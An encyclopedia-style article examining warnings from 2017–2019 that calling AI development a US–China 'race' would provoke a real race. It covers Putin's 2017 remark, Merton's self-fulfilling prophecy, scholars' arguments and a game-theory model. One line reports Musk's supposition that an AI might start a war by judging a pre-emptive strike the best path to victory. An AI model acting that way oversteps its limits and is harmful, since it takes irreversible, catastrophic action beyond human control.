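# Warnings that AI arms-race rhetoric would become self-fulfilling

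## Putin's 2017 remark and the ideas behind the warnings

Politicians, generals and company heads often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between countries, above all between the United States and China. Between 2017 and 2019, several scholars warned that this "race framing", which presents AI development as a contest that one side will win and the other lose, was itself a danger. They argued that if governments came to believe they were in a race, they would begin racing, their rivals would notice and speed up, and a contest that had existed mostly in speeches would become real. Some of the warnings started from a single sentence that the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, spoke on 1 September 2017.

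### What Putin said, and who repeated it

Putin made the remark to schoolchildren on 1 September, the first day of the Russian school year, during an "open lesson" in the Yaroslavl region. More than a million pupils were expected to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). Much of the event was about choosing a profession. Sherwin (2017), in *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren*, also linked it to domestic politics, since elections were coming and the Kremlin may have wanted to show that it had not lost its hold on young people.

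In 2017, Putin said that AI was the future for all humankind and that it brought colossal opportunities along with threats that were hard to predict. He then said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." That line became widely known through news agencies and the state-funded broadcaster RT. The opening remarks that the Kremlin published don't mention AI.

In the same talk, Putin said he did not want anyone to gain a monopoly over AI, and he offered to share Russian expertise with other countries, according to the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler of the world'* (2017). Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reports that he compared this to the way Russia shares its nuclear technology, and complains that "more excitable outlets"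 had turned the remark into a plan for Russian world conquest. Putin's other comments were less reassuring. He predicted that drones would fight future wars and that the side whose drones lost would have to surrender, and he told the pupils that Russia had to start work at once if it did not want to wait at the back of the line.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, responded on Twitter three days later. He shared an article with Putin's comments, named China, Russia and, soon, every country strong in computer science, and wrote: "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo." In a second post, which The Moscow Times also carried, he added that one of the AIs might start the war if it judged a pre-emptive strike the most likely path to victory. Fortune (2017) recalled that in July he had already called AI the greatest risk facing civilisation and asked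 for government oversight.

CNAS's *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), an opinion article by Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, appeared on 5 September. The rest of its headline was "Whoever masters AI will run the world", which attributed Putin's premise to Musk as well. Musk had not written this; he had called the competition a likely cause of war. On 8 September, Simonite (2017), in *For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race*, opened with the same sentence from the school lesson, under a title that treated the arms race as fact. Coverage mostly left out the softer half of Putin's answer. Levine (2017), in *Russia, AI, and the future of war*, wrote that it was "lost in the din", and connected the alarm with Putin's recent record of unsettling the West.

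*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. By 2019, according to Foreign Affairs' *Killer Apps* (2019), which was itself one of the warnings, his view had become common in the world's capitals. Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, told a conference in November 2019 that the first nation to harness AI would have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many, many years" and that America had to get there first. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported the quotation in *US Defence Secretary Esper Warns Russia, China Flex AI Military Muscles* (2019). In another speech, which the U.S. Department of Defense published, Esper quoted Putin's "ruler of the world" line directly after saying that the United States must not cede the high ground to "revisionist powers".

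Putin's remark gave a head of state's authority, and a very quotable form, to a belief that already had other sources. Allen argued in 2017 that security leaders in the United States and China increasingly held the same view. That April, the Pentagon had started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video. In July, China had published its plan to lead the world in AI.

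### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The claim that talk of a race could produce one applies an idea that the American sociologist Robert K. Merton named in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Merton began from a sentence by an earlier sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Sociologists call this the Thomas theorem. People act on what they take a situation to be, so a mistaken reading can have effects as real as those of a correct one. Thomas called such a reading the "definition of the situation", which the American Sociological Association's *William I. Thomas* lists as one of his two main contributions.

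Merton's illustration is an invented bank, the Last National, in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail, and depositors start queuing to withdraw their savings. Each person who joins the queue makes the rumour more credible to the next. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors on one day, so when enough of them come, the bank really does fail, and the depositors can say that they were right.

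Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". This excludes the many beliefs that were correct to begin with, as well as the many false beliefs that have consequences, as the Thomas theorem says, but never come true. Merton thought people inside the situation could easily miss the difference, because the prophet cites what happened as proof that he was right from the start, and so the error persists.

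Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets out the sequence in a form that one can test:

1. X believes that Y is *p*.
2. X therefore does *b*.
3. Because of *b*, Y becomes *p*.

In what Biggs calls reactive conflict, X attacks Y because X believes Y is aggressive, and Y fights back. Biggs adds a requirement that Merton had left implicit, that at least some of those involved must mistakenly think Y was aggressive all along. X's belief is self-fulfilling only if Y would have behaved differently had X believed something else about Y and acted on that. If Y would have attacked anyway, X simply predicted Y's behavior correctly.

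Biggs also loosens Merton's word "false" to "false or arbitrary", meaning that a different belief would have produced a different reality. When police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it may make little sense to ask whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand, but one can ask whether it would have gone home had the police held off. Biggs's wording suits the AI case better than Merton's because, quite possibly, neither Washington nor Beijing had a settled intention about AI in 2017 for the other to be right or wrong about.

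Merton also mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's conduct so that the predicted thing fails to happen. The scholars who warned about race framing presumably hoped their warnings would work this way. To break the circle of a self-fulfilling prophecy, people have to abandon their original definition of the situation, but Merton did not expect them to do so merely because someone told them the truth. He put more trust in institutions. Bank suspensions in the United States averaged 635 a year in the 1920s and 2,276 a year in the period around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the federal government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28. Depositors were no wiser than before, but they no longer had a reason to run. By the same reasoning, asking officials to stop saying "race" would achieve little unless something also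 gave them grounds to feel safe.

### Security dilemmas and kinds of race

In one of Merton's shorter examples, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Their representatives grow estranged, and each nation counters the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own. Stockpiles grow until the expectation of war helps to bring war about. The quotation marks are Merton's, and they suggest what scholars of international politics call the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

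Suppose a country automates its air defences so that it can react to a surprise attack within seconds. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the system exists to stop an attack or to protect the country while it launches one, because the equipment would look much the same in either case. The neighbour assumes the second and automates too. The first country now faces a quicker opponent than before, so neither country is safer, although both have spent money.

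A security dilemma differs from a self-fulfilling prophecy in that nobody has to believe anything false. Each government may think that the other is probably just frightened, and build anyway because it might be wrong. Biggs describes the same lopsided stakes in a bank run. A depositor loses little by withdrawing savings from a sound bank but could lose everything by leaving them in a failing one, so even someone who only half believes the rumour does well to withdraw at once. States that describe each other quite accurately can therefore still end up racing, and in that case rhetoric would deserve little of the blame.

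The word "race" also covers two different things. An arms race is a build-up of military capability in which each side reacts to the other's increases. An innovation race is a competition to develop and sell a technology first, and it need not have a military aim. Drug companies often compete this way, and patients can benefit from a new medicine even when a foreign firm develops it first, whereas a country does not benefit from a rival's missiles.

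Putin's lesson contained elements of both ordinary competition and an arms race. In his opening remarks he told the pupils that they would have to outdo competitors all over the world, adding that he did not mean enemies. His prediction about drones fits an arms race. AI makes it easy to move from one to the other because the same chips, software and researchers can serve a shopping site or an air force. In *AGI*, a set of slides from 2019, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguishes some of the contests that the word "race" covers, including those over national strategies, research talent, business applications, emerging markets and military uses. He notes that these contests have different leaders and that the leaders change.

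Describing the development of a technology as a race implies a finish line. For most technologies that is an exaggeration, since the firm or country that comes second usually gets the technology too. The argument that AI has a real finish line rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. One developer might be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. If that system could also do AI research, it might improve itself faster than anyone else could follow, and its owner could turn the growing gap into economic and military power. Meyer linked Putin's dislike of a monopoly to the fear of such an advantage, which he attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Musk. Ó hÉigeartaigh asks whether an unassailable lead is achievable at all, and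 writes "Beliefs matter" beneath the question.

The ideas behind the warnings apply to only one part of Putin's sentence. Believing that the leader in AI will rule the world cannot make it true, because that depends on what the technology can do. But believing that other countries are racing for the lead can change how governments act. They could therefore end up in a real race for an advantage that does not exist. If the advantage does exist, the arms-race framing was right about the stakes from the start, and the case against it has to rest on how racing affects everyone's safety.

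### Three questions for the evidence

Speeches, strategy papers and laws can show whether the language spread, provided that one checks whether they refer to an arms race, an innovation race or something vaguer.

Whether racing followed must be judged by conduct, not words. Relevant conduct includes military spending, restrictions on a rival's access to technology, shortened safety testing and abandoned talks. The most important evidence is signs that one side acted in reaction to the other.

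Whether the language caused the racing is by far the hardest question to answer, and Merton's own example shows why. Biggs reviews the statistical studies of American bank runs before federal deposit insurance. Runs did hit sound banks. For the panic of 1893, researchers could not distinguish the banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened from those that escaped untouched. But Biggs finds little evidence that runs often caused solvent banks to fail. In the 1930s, and specifically in the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his parable, the banks that failed had differed from the survivors before the trouble started, so the rumours were often about banks that really were weak.

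Anyone who blames race framing for an AI race also has to rule out that the race would have happened anyway. They don't have hundreds of cases to compare, as there were with banks, and they can't observe how events would have gone without Putin's 2017 remark. The economic historians' method still offers some guidance. They tested how well a bank's finances and outside shocks predicted its failure, and considered panic as a possible cause only of what those factors left unexplained. For AI, that means estimating how much racing would have resulted anyway from commercial profit, technical progress and existing military rivalry, then checking whether much remains for the rhetoric to explain.

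## What scholars warned between 2017 and 2019

Some scholars who criticised race framing between 2017 and 2019 thought that talking about an AI arms race would start one. Others objected that "arms race" was a bad description of what countries were doing with AI, which could be true even if the words had no effect on anybody. A self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense requires both a mistaken belief and an effect that makes it come true, so a scholar who shows only that the label is wrong has not shown that using it would cause a race.

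### Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on talking, racing and winning

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, gave one of the earliest of these warnings and the most carefully broken down. They dated the text 15 November 2017, eleven weeks after Putin's school lesson, and presented it the following February in New Orleans, at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. Both were executive directors of research centres at the University of Cambridge, Stephen Cave at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The paper shared the conference's best paper award, which the Partnership on AI sponsored, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018). The Partnership brings together the world's leading AI firms, so the warning reached the industry from the start.

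"An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks" examined the rhetoric of a "race for strategic advantage", which it found both in military discussions of AI and well outside them. It argued that this rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, as companies' research groups competed for a small pool of talented researchers and states such as China announced ambitious goals for leadership. The warning therefore doesn't quite fit Merton's parable, in which a false rumor ruins a sound bank, because by the paper's account some competition already existed when people began to call it a race. The important question is whether a different description in 2017 would have made the competition milder.

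David Abel, a computer scientist then at Brown University, was in the audience and wrote down the argument as the two men presented it. Abel (2018), in *AAAI 2018 Notes*, records three groups of risks:

- **Rhetoric alone.** It gets in the way of the broad debate and consultation that AI needs, and it can spark an actual race.
- **Rhetoric together with a race.** Developers cut corners on safety, and the risk of real conflict goes up.
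- **Somebody winning the race.** Power ends up in few hands, with the risk of abuse and of further conflict.

Only the two risks in the top group come from the language itself. Debate can suffer even if there is no race and the supposed competitor is doing nothing unusual. If ministers believe that a foreign government is about to overtake them, a year of public consultation on face recognition looks like a year lost, and people who ask what the technology is for can seem to be holding up the national effort.

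The other risk from arms-race rhetoric is that it becomes self-fulfilling. In Abel's notes, this appears as "Can spark an actual race", which is about as close as the talk came to Merton's idea. The word "can" is cautious, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh didn't give a probability or say how much rhetoric it would take, or from whom.

In Abel's notes, corner-cutting and conflict arise only once a race is under way. Matthijs Maas, another speaker in the same session, gave reasons to expect the corner-cutting to matter. AI systems are complex, opaque, fast and tightly coupled, so a fault in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Maas concluded that no design can rule out accidents in such systems entirely, and that neither automatic fail-safes nor a human supervisor can be relied on alone. The people who build and operate AI also have goals besides safety, and competitive pressure makes all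 these problems worse. On this view, a developer who skips a month of testing to stay ahead gives up one of the few protections available.

The dangers of someone winning an AI race have little to do with rhetoric. If one company or state gained a decisive strategic advantage, its power over everyone else would be a problem. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh raise this point to challenge the race framing's assumption that the trouble ends when the right side wins. Even citizens of the winning country might have reason to worry, since a government that no foreign rival can check may be just as hard to check from within.

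### What they wanted researchers to do

The two authors proposed other ways of describing the effort to build powerful AI. Abel lists three: AI for the global good, cooperation on safety-critical systems, and responsible development to earn public trust. These descriptions were based on a plan to spread the power and benefits of AI widely, so that it would matter less who built it first.

A credible promise to share the gains from AI would do more than a change of vocabulary. It would work like the deposit insurance in Merton's essay, because a country that expects a fair share even if it comes second has less reason to race. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in his 2019 slides on AGI. He described an ideal world in which AGI is a globally cooperative venture and people everywhere are convinced that they will benefit, and he raised for discussion a joint international project to develop AGI and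 a global agreement on sharing its benefits.

The promise is hard to make credible. Both men had attended a workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, a month before the date on their paper. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who ran the event for the AI company GoodAI and wrote it up, came away asking what would make the winner of an AI race keep earlier agreements or share anything, and they left the question open. Deposit insurance worked because a government guaranteed it, but nobody can guarantee a promise made by a developer who is about to become more powerful than every government. So sharing the benefits looks more workable when the prize is modest than when it is a decisive strategic advantage, which is the prospect that frightens people into racing.

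Abel's notes also mention a possible "information hazard", meaning information that does harm by spreading even when it is true. Researchers who tell politicians how powerful AI will be, whether to win funding or to urge caution, may persuade them that AI is worth racing for. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore wanted researchers to promote positive narratives themselves and to lobby policymakers for them.

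This advice may not have worked. It asks people who believe that AI might be enormously powerful to be careful about saying so, while companies with products to sell are saying it to officials. In the Tokyo report, Rosa and colleagues argued against silence: if a race is happening, "we won't achieve anything by not discussing it". They also feared that frightening media coverage would bring excessive regulation, whereas Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that race talk would remove restraints.

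The workshop participants were less sure that a race was bad. Some argued that competition can focus effort and bring out the best solutions, and that it should be guided. GoodAI was even looking for a new title for its planned prize round on "AI Race Avoidance", because it no longer proposed avoiding the race. But the report agrees with the Cambridge pair that the race's prize has to change, because in a good future "it needs to be okay to come second".

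### Harm from the perception of a race

Paul Scharre, a military analyst at CNAS, made the boldest of the predictions in Foreign Affairs in April 2019. He argued that the real danger was countries' belief that they were racing, which "will prompt everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems", and that they were mistaken to fear falling behind. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had said that rhetoric *can* start a race, which then encourages corner-cutting, while Scharre said that the perception of a race *will* lead directly to unsafe systems.

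Scharre's argument also depends less on what the rival does. He wrote that countries in their desire to win "risk endangering themselves just as much as their opponents". Suppose an air force believes that its opponent will soon have drones that choose their own targets. It halves the testing period for its own drones and puts them into service with a fault that makes them mistake ambulances for armoured vehicles. Even if the opponent never had such a programme, the air force's own decision has left both it and anyone in an ambulance worse off than if it had waited.

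Scharre had noticed how widely the perception of an AI arms race had already spread. More than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, and in early 2019 the White House launched the American AI Initiative and the Pentagon published an AI strategy. These initiatives suggest that governments were taking AI seriously, but they don't show that anyone had cut testing short, and a national strategy may deal mostly with civilian matters such as universities. In CNAS (2021), Scharre argued more firmly that the arms-race framing "fails to match reality", but he still held that military competition in AI brought real risks.

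In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, the philosopher Thilo Hagendorff cited Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh in warning that under race rhetoric developers would treat ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them. He also argued that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely, along with cooperation and dialogue between research groups and companies. This sweeping claim is harder to test than the one he cites, because if the narrative and a real race have the same effects, corner-cutting can't show which of them caused it. By early 2019, Hagendorff believed that in practice an AI race had "long since established itself".

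Other writers were mainly concerned with relations between the United States and China. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, an essay by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding that Foreign Affairs published in November 2018, began with figures on the spread of the phrase "AI arms race". Before 2016, a Google search for it returned fewer than 300 results. By the time they wrote, it returned more than 50,000, and a new article on the subject was appearing in the LexisNexis news database virtually every week. Counts of search results are crude, and these include articles that used the phrase to criticize it, but such a large rise in under three years is hard to explain by the counting method.

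A review of Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers* warned in its subtitle about "zero-sum thinking", the assumption that whatever one country gains the other must lose. It said that the picture of the United States and China presented by Lee, an investor and former head of Google in China, could encourage such thinking. Opinion about Chinese strength was divided at the time. The president of an American technology trade group had told Politico that fears of a Chinese edge were "grounded in hysteria". The disagreement matters because overestimating a rival gives a government a reason to speed up that it would not otherwise have.

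Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (March 2019) describes how zero-sum thinking might do damage through export controls, the rules limiting what technology can be sold abroad. Officials who believe in an arms race will want to keep AI with military uses from reaching China, so they have to separate military AI from civilian AI. R. David Edelman of MIT thought that this "may be impossible", and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, said that "the chance of making an error is quite large". Officials who can't tell the two apart may restrict too much and cut their own companies off from money and knowledge they need. The article concludes that treating the competition as an arms race with a single winner could drive the American and Chinese technology industries apart, and that the national security establishment should stop using the term.

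In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, published in Foreign Policy in December, Alexander Pascal and Tim Hwang (2019) argued that dialogue with China and "a practical, nuanced mix of competition and cooperation" would serve American interests better than an arms-race approach. They opened with Andrew Yang, a technology entrepreneur seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, who had told a television audience that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". By then the phrase had spread from defence circles to an election debate.

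Pascal and Hwang traced the arms-race mentality mainly to the belief that autonomous weapons will be decisive in international conflicts. *Competition or Cooperation?*, a newsletter summary of their article, gives the two consequences they feared: powers that treat AI as winner-take-all will lose the benefits of working together, and the mindset could lead to escalating conflict. If they were right about the cause, changing the mentality would require persuading defence ministries that autonomous weapons won't decide wars, or at least won't decide them in favour of whoever has them first, and asking journalists to choose other words would do little.

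### Whether "arms race" was the right name

Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, is often cited alongside these authors, but her main objection was that the term "arms race" was too narrow. In *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (Defense One, April 2018), she accepted that military competition in AI was real. But she compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, and pointed to effects that the term leaves out. Automation could put enough people out of work to provoke a new Luddite movement, and uneven gains could widen inequality within and between countries.

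Kania still called AI a strategic technology with implications for national competitiveness, and she expected the American and Chinese economies to gain the most from it. A reader could conclude from her article that the contest was larger than an arms race and more important to win. Her evidence that the term "arms race" was too narrow gives little support to the idea that using it would cause one, so she probably does not belong among the scholars who predicted a self-fulfilling prophecy.

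In *The frame problem*, Heather Roff (2019), then a researcher at Cambridge, told the news media to stop describing the global competition as an arms race because this "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". She also argued that AI is a component, usually one part of a system that does something else. She suggested that people talk about "AI +", so that a conversation about AI in medical scanning or missiles would be about that application. She argued that policymakers could not write good rules for AI if they were vague about what they meant by it.

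Mecklin (2019), the editor's introduction to the issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that carried Roff's article, quotes her objection that competition in research, adoption and deployment across whole economies "is not really an arms race". Roff also warned that framing it in military terms risks the adoption of matching policies, and the introduction calls the arms-race orientation potentially dangerous as well as inaccurate. The inaccuracy can lead to the danger, because a government that mistakes competition in hospital software for an arms race will respond with measures such as secrecy, export bans and military budgets, and a foreign government will judge it by those measures.

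Many people disagreed about whether to call AI competition an arms race. *Mainframes*, a study of AI metaphors by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites Kania and Zwetsloot's group alongside Crispin Rovere's 2020 article *Explained: The Artificial Intelligence Race is an Arms Race*. This dispute doesn't settle whether the rhetoric was self-fulfilling. Even if the label was accurate by 2020, a defender of the warnings could argue that two years of alarm had made it accurate, while a critic could argue that it had been accurate all along.

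### Forecasts of a race that did not blame the rhetoric

Some observers expected a race for reasons other than rhetoric. In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth argued that machine learning would transform economies and armed forces, and that the resulting instability would force governments to act. He expected an accelerating arms race between the leading countries, and he thought states would also protect national champions, block foreign takeovers of their AI companies and compete for talent. Hogarth hoped that countries would eventually cooperate and treat AI as a global public good, but he didn't expect kinder language to prevent the race.

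Hogarth's account is the most useful rival to the warnings because it predicts much of the same behaviour from a different cause, the technology itself. In his view, governments race because AI is becoming valuable and dangerous, and they talk about a race because they are in one. If he was right, the world would have ended up in roughly the same place even if Putin had not talked about AI on 1 September 2017. Both accounts predict events such as larger budgets or a blocked takeover, so those events can't show which is right.

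A few observations could help distinguish Hogarth's account from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's. Hogarth's forecast implies that governments with the means to compete would speed up after advances in the technology, however peaceful the prevailing language. If Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were right that rhetoric could spark a race, some governments would speed up after hearing a rival's threats or boasts, even in years when the technology had changed little. Both accounts could also be true, since technology could create the pressure for a race and rhetoric could determine how hostile it became.

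CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* said in September 2018 that an AI arms race "is coming", but that it wouldn't look like the one described in newspapers. It expected many races, among many countries and sometimes violent groups, with a blurred line between civilian and military work, because AI is software with general uses, unlike the battleships and nuclear weapons of earlier arms races. Roff and Kania used almost the same facts about AI to argue that "arms race" was the wrong term. The facts seem compatible with either description, so authors can choose one based on whether they want governments to prepare or to calm down.

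The Tokyo workshop had made a similar point in 2017. Rosa and colleagues wrote that race dynamics may develop whatever the people involved are trying to do. A laboratory that hurries to cure diseases puts the same pressure on its competitors as one that hurries to get rich. The participants provisionally assumed that the race in 2017 was towards gradually better narrow AI, meaning systems that each do one kind of task, and that it had no single winner. They thought that a widely recognised, winner-takes-all race to self-improving AGI might begin later, "possibly 15 years" away, and they listed several ways they could be wrong.

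### Five claims to test

Five claims drawn from these texts can be checked against later events. No single author made all of them in this form, and some were asserted much more firmly than others.

Roff warned that military framing "risks" the adoption of policies to match. She described only a risk, so a government could have used the phrase "arms race" for years without adopting such policies and still not have proved her wrong. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about lost debate is related, since a government that stops consulting people has also changed how it makes policy. The claim that framing turns into policy would be weaker if officials had kept saying "race" in speeches while laws, budgets and trade rules followed other purposes, or if they had consulted the public as widely as before. A restrictive policy that officials had already planned for older military reasons would be poor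 evidence for the claim.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that arms-race rhetoric "can" spark a race by provoking rivals. For that to happen, a foreign government must hear the talk, believe that it signals a real intention, and then do something it would not otherwise have done. The claim would fail if the rival's programme were already fixed before the talk reached it, or carried on at the same pace when the talk grew louder. China's plan to lead the world in AI dates from July 2017, so it can't have been a reaction to Putin's remark that September, although it might have been a reaction to earlier American behaviour. Nearly nine years after Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still warns only that China, even if it isn't racing, may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold.

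**It would weaken safety.** Scharre asserted this most firmly. He said it was enough for countries to perceive a race, while Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's talk linked corner-cutting to an actual one. Scharre would have been wrong if governments and companies that believed in the race had kept their testing as thorough as before or made it stricter. Hurried releases aren't enough to prove him right, because two companies in the same Californian city may rush for fear of losing customers to each other, and they would probably do so even if China had no AI industry. Supporting his claim requires evidence that someone shortened a test or dropped a rule because of the foreign rival.

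**It would crowd out cooperation.** Pascal and Hwang warned that this would happen between governments if the great powers adopted a winner-take-all approach. The Nextgov article extended the warning to companies, and Hagendorff extended it to research groups. Evidence against the claim would include rival governments signing serious AI agreements while describing themselves as racing, or steady numbers of joint research papers and cross-border investments. Failed talks would be weaker evidence for the claim than they seem, because long-standing disputes between Washington and Beijing over trade and Taiwan could sink a negotiation on AI regardless of the rhetoric.

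**It would raise the risk of conflict.** Musk had said something similar in September 2017, but Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made it part of an argument, and Pascal and Hwang later warned that the mindset could lead to escalation. This is the most conditional of the claims. In Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's version, the talk has to start or accompany a race, and the race has to make governments more willing to threaten or strike. Even then, conflict only becomes more likely, so years without a war between great powers would hardly refute the claim. Better evidence against it would be rival armed forces becoming more cautious with AI as the race talk grew, for instance by agreeing to keep humans in charge of certain weapons. A supporter of racing can also claim the reverse, that a clear lead deters attack, and a long peace would fit that theory equally well.

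## How talk of a race can start one

To start a race, a speech has to set off a chain of events. A foreign government hears the speech and comes to think that the speaker's country is more likely to race. Racing then looks like the foreign government's own best choice, so it speeds up its AI programme. The speaker's country notices and speeds up too. Any of these steps can fail to happen, and presumably most speeches don't start a race. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when a speech would be enough to start one.

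### An assurance game

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing, without knowing what the other will do. A country that restrains itself tests its AI systems thoroughly before using them, while a country that races skips whatever slows it down. The payoffs below are invented and are the same for both countries.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
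| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both countries like mutual restraint best. Racing against a restrained rival brings a lead but also a lot of poorly tested software, so it has a payoff of only 3. If both race, they run the same risks and neither gets much of a lead. The worst result for either country is to hold back while the other races.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Let *p* be one government's estimate of the probability that its rival will race. Restraint is then worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Racing is the better choice when *p* is above 1/3.

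A government that sees a 40% chance of its rival racing should therefore race too, even though it thinks the rival will probably hold back. It is like Merton's half-convinced depositor, who joins the queue at the bank in case the bank fails.

### What a speech has to change

Suppose Beijing initially sees a 1/4 chance that the United States is racing. At those odds, it expects a payoff of 3 from restraint and 2.75 from racing, so it holds back. Then an American official announces that the United States must win the AI race. How much Beijing should raise its estimate depends on how much more likely such a statement is from a country that is racing than from one that is holding back.

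Imagine 100 countries, of which 25 are racing and 75 are not. If officials talk this way in 60% of the racing countries and only 20% of the others, there will be 15 such countries in each group. So when Beijing hears the statement, it should put the chance that the speaker's country is racing at 1/2. At those odds, racing is worth 2.5 to Beijing and restraint only 2, so it races.

If half of the restrained countries also have officials who talk like that, the statement is only 1.2 times as likely to come from a racing country as from a restrained one. Hearing it raises Beijing's estimate to about 0.29, and restraint is still slightly better. With these payoffs and a starting estimate of 1/4, a statement makes racing the better choice only if it is more than 1.5 times as likely to come from a racing country.

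This is a problem for the warnings. A phrase that ministers everywhere use in every budget debate is weak evidence of which country is racing, so race language should become less alarming as it spreads. But weak evidence adds up. Three independent statements, each 1.2 times as likely to come from a racing country as from one that isn't racing, would raise Beijing's estimate to about 0.37, which is enough. A worried analyst might also treat ten speakers repeating Putin's sentence as independent, though they aren't.

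Once Beijing speeds up, Washington would get 2 for racing and 0 for restraint, so it races too. If the American official only wanted a bigger research budget, and the United States wasn't racing when he spoke, Beijing's conclusion was false at first and became true because Beijing acted on it. This fits Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

An arms race is much harder to leave than to enter. If each government is 90% sure that the other is racing, a calming statement has to be more than 18 times as likely to come from a restrained country as from a racing one before restraint becomes the better choice again. A racing country can easily make a friendly speech, so speeches will rarely meet that standard. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre might meet it, because a country that was secretly racing would be reluctant to do so.

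Talk can also matter by making the prize seem larger. Putin's remark was about the size of the prize and gave little information about who was racing for it. If Beijing comes to value racing alone at 3.5 instead of 3, the threshold for racing falls from 1/3 to 1/5. Beijing will then race even if it still puts the chance that the United States will race at 1/4.

### When racing is always the better choice

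If the payoff for racing alone rises to 5, racing is worth 5 − 3*p* and restraint 4 − 4*p*, so racing is better by 1 + *p* whatever the rival does. Even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint will race. Both countries end up with 2 when they could have had 4, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Neither reassurance nor alarming speeches can change this outcome, because both countries would race anyway.

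That is roughly the world Ian Hogarth described in 2018, in which the technology itself pushes governments to compete. He and the scholars who blamed rhetoric disagree partly about whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage and think making AI safe is fairly easy will lean towards 5. People who expect hurried AI to harm its own makers will lean towards 3 or lower. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. If she is right, some countries may be racing because they have misjudged their own interests.

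The payoff of 5 also needs explaining. Governments may value the lead so highly because of what the technology can do, or because speakers have told them for years that the winner takes everything. Only in the second case is rhetoric responsible, because it had already changed an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. An observer who sees only two countries racing can't tell which explanation is right.

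### A speaker who wants a conflict

The official in the example above was careless, but *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2012), studies a speaker who provokes on purpose. In its model, two leaders, A and B, each choose a hawkish or a dovish action, and only the leader knows how much they would lose by being hawkish. Leaders who would lose very little are hawkish whatever they expect, and those who would lose a great deal are always dovish. Moderates in between do what they think the other leader will do.

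The invented game fits this scheme. Subtracting 4 from every payoff gives a moderate for whom the cost of racing is 2, the benefit of getting ahead of a restrained rival is 1, and the loss from holding back while the rival races is 4. If the payoff for racing alone is 5, the benefit rises to 3, which exceeds the cost, and the same leader becomes a hawk, who races whatever the rival does.

Some conflict arises in this model before anyone speaks. Leaders who are almost hawks act hawkishly in case the other side is a true hawk, which gives slightly milder leaders a reason to do the same, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström call this a "hawkish cascade". An opposite cascade starts from the committed doves, and the two meet among the leaders in between.

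Then they add an extremist in A's country, who can only send a public message. Everybody knows he wants A to be hawkish. He also wants B to stay dovish, which is why B takes him seriously. Provoking B makes B more aggressive, so the extremist does it only when it will also turn A from a dove into a hawk. This happens when A is a moderate who would have held back but can be frightened into acting.

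B can work this out, so when he hears the provocation, he expects A to be hawkish and becomes hawkish himself, unless he is a committed dove. A expects this and acts accordingly. Both leaders end up in a conflict they would rather have avoided, even though neither misread the other. The provocation can have this effect without containing any true information about weapons or AI, as long as it is public and comes from someone whose motives both sides understand.

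Baliga and Sjöström prove that every type of leader in both countries, including the hawks in the extremist's own country who share his aims, would be better off without him. Even his silence does damage, because B infers from it that A is not one of the easily frightened moderates, who would have been peaceful if left alone, and so has more reason to suspect a hawk.

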